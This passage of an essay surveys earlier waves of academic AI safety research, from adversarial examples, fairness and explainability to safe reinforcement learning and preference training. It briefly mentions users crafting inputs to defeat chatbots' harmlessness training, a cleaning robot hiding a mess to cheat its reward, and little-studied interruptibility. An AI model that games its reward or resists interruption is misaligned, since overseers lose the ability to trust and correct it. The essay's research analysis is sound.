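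With chatbots, researchers eventually had the realistic attackers that Gilmer's team had asked for. In 2023 Carlini and others tested whether models trained to be helpful and harmless stay harmless when a user designs inputs to defeat that training. Users really do this, and they can type whatever they like. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the move to language models made progress harder to measure. The small-change problem was still largely unsolved after a decade, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often ask another model to judge harm, so a defense that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly without being effective.

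Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field looks worse only because it has finally taken on real security problems. They accept that demonstrating a real danger can be valuable even without a precise measure, but they want papers to state whether their goal is security or scientific understanding. Gilmer's team made nearly the same request in 2018.

### Fairness and explainability

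Research on fairness began with harm to people from systems already in use. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined software that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with about 24 percent of white defendants. Academics could measure such gaps in error rates, but they soon found that reasonable measures conflict. One identity shows why:

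false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and t is the share of reoffenders that the software rates as high-risk. Suppose v and t are both 60 percent for two groups. If half of one group reoffends, its false positive rate is 40 percent. If 40 percent of the other group reoffends, its false positive rate is 27 percent. Making high-risk ratings equally reliable therefore makes the false positive rates unequal, and people cannot determine by calculation whether equal reliability or equal error rates matter more.

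Fairness never acquired a single score like robust accuracy, which may be why researchers kept arguing about the underlying concern. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 fairness papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, more than four times as many as on alignment training. Human studies appeared in 10.5 percent of ethics papers, a category that includes fairness, and in 1.1 percent of safety papers. Still, 68.5 percent of ethics papers relied on automatic metrics, which suggests that much of this research also involved little direct contact with the people it was about.

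The goal of explainability research was even less settled. People wanted to understand why a model had rejected a loan application or diagnosed a disease, but Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found no agreement on what counts as an explanation. They warned that a system could produce a plausible explanation that was wrong. In 2018, other researchers had shown that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar results even after the model's parameters were randomized, so the highlighted images could hardly explain what the model had learned.

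Juric and colleagues identified interpretability, including explainability, as the biggest source of growth in safety research up to 2019. A standard benchmark probably helped adversarial robustness grow, but explainability grew without one.

### Safe reinforcement learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, was an attempt to turn worries about advanced AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could study. Its example was a cleaning robot. The problems included how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase, hiding a mess to cheat on its reward, or putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting. They also included how to supervise the robot when human feedback is limited, and how to make it cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

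The wet mop was an example of unsafe exploration, which suited existing methods well. Researchers gave each accident a cost and trained the agent to solve:

maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

If the cost limit d is 25, an agent that earns 15 points of reward with a cost of 20 beats one that earns 20 points with a cost of 30. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move toward goals while avoiding hazards. This was progress on accidents, but it assumes that someone has written down the right reward and costs, and much of the original worry was that people would get them wrong.

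The other problems received less attention. Juric and colleagues found little work on reward hacking or on ensuring that people can interrupt an AI system, though they suspected that some organizations were keeping such research private. The problem of expensive feedback led more directly to preference training. Paul Christiano and John Schulman helped write *Concrete Problems*, and Christiano and Amodei published their paper on learning from human preferences the following year.

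Some academic research remained concerned with safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that the motives for earlier research on training safer agents were mostly technical, while later papers more often aimed explicitly to match a machine's rewards to human goals.

### What earlier reviews counted as safety

Both of these reviews define safety broadly. Juric and colleagues included technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and searched for publications from 1985 to 2019. Their keywords suggest how broad the search was, with 1,017 documents mentioning decision trees and 929 mentioning fuzzy systems. Many of the people who wrote these documents probably wouldn't have described their work as AI safety.

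Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 papers whose stated motive was a clear need for safe AI. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior and included a few papers on existential risk.

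The review concludes that AI safety extends ordinary engineering safety and shouldn't belong only to people worried about extinction. The papers it covered support the claim that academics used safety language for many purposes. But searching for "robust" was bound to find work on noisy data, and the review left out online forums and most preprints, where researchers worried about extinction often wrote. Academics had a substantial safety literature before ChatGPT by these broader definitions, but very little by the narrower one that Silva and Oduro use.

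### What the waves have in common

| Subject | Original concern | What researchers measured | Later link to the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Attackers, and strange errors by neural networks | Accuracy after tiny changes to images | Weak in most defense papers, stronger with chatbots |
| Fairness | Discrimination against real people | Differences in results between groups | Still strong, though often indirect |
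| Explainability | Decisions that nobody can check | Several measures, none standard | Disputed |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Agents that cause accidents or pursue the wrong goal | Reward within a limit on cost | Stronger for accidents than for wrong goals |
| Preference alignment | AI systems whose goals differ from people's | Which answers people or other models prefer | Strong in some work on flawed rewards, weak in much work on chatbots |

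Adversarial robustness is the closest parallel. Gilmer and colleagues noted that clear rules had made follow-up research easy, and that the best solutions mostly optimized the standard metric directly. Researchers could similarly produce DPO variants and optimize chatbot rankings directly. But while failing a test on slightly altered inputs is at least evidence of a security problem, losing a preference comparison isn't necessarily evidence of a safety problem, because people may dislike an answer that correctly refuses a request.

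Company funding doesn't clearly distinguish preference research from the earlier waves either. Google employed several leading researchers on adversarial examples, and OpenAI built Safety Gym. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded programs on both explainability and defenses against adversarial attacks, while Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded fairness research. None of the reviews measures how much research each source funded.

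### How preference research differed

Preference research seems to have grown faster than research on adversarial robustness. Gilmer's team found well over fifty papers on defenses about four and a half years after Szegedy's discovery of adversarial examples, while about 180 preprints on human feedback appeared in the first eight months of 2023, judging from Movva and colleagues' count. The comparison is rough because neither count is complete and machine learning was a much smaller field in 2018.

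Preference researchers also started with a product that millions of people were using. Adversarial robustness work on stop signs mostly concerned a hypothetical attack on cars that few people could buy. Fairness researchers did have products to study, since courts and banks were already using software to make decisions about people. But they often studied those products in order to criticize them, so a working product doesn't guarantee that researchers will adopt its maker's goals.

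Academics had less access to the best chatbot models than to the image classifiers used in adversarial robustness research. They could train the classifiers themselves and inspect every parameter, and Carlini and colleagues told them to assume that attackers could do so too. Companies held the best chatbot models and could change them without telling anyone. This made results hard to reproduce, and open models solved only part of the problem.

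Easily obtained labels helped research on both adversarial robustness and preference alignment. Robustness researchers could alter a picture of a cat and reuse its label, but somebody had to collect judgments about chatbot answers. Once companies had released such judgments and GPT-4 could imitate human judges, preference researchers could get labels almost as easily.

### What a few cases can show about causes

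The earlier waves of research are good evidence that academics can shift from a broad aim to a measurable substitute without the influence of a successful chatbot. They don't rule out commercial influence, since companies also wanted better image classifiers. They also don't show how much smaller preference research would have been without ChatGPT.

Comparing preference research with three or four earlier subjects can't separate the effects of the plausible causes of its growth, because there are more causes than cases. A famous product, free data and newly available open models all arrived at almost the same time. The cases also aren't independent. The same conferences published much of the work, deep learning was growing throughout, and some people, including Amodei and Christiano, helped start more than one wave of research.

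The comparison is weaker still because it includes only subjects that became popular. Reward hacking and interruptibility were also on research agendas, but attracted few academics before chatbots. A better study would start with every problem listed in the safety agendas of 2015 and 2016 and record when each gained a benchmark, usable models, cheap data and a commercial application. Researchers could then check which of these usually came before growth, and whether problems that lacked them continued to attract little research.
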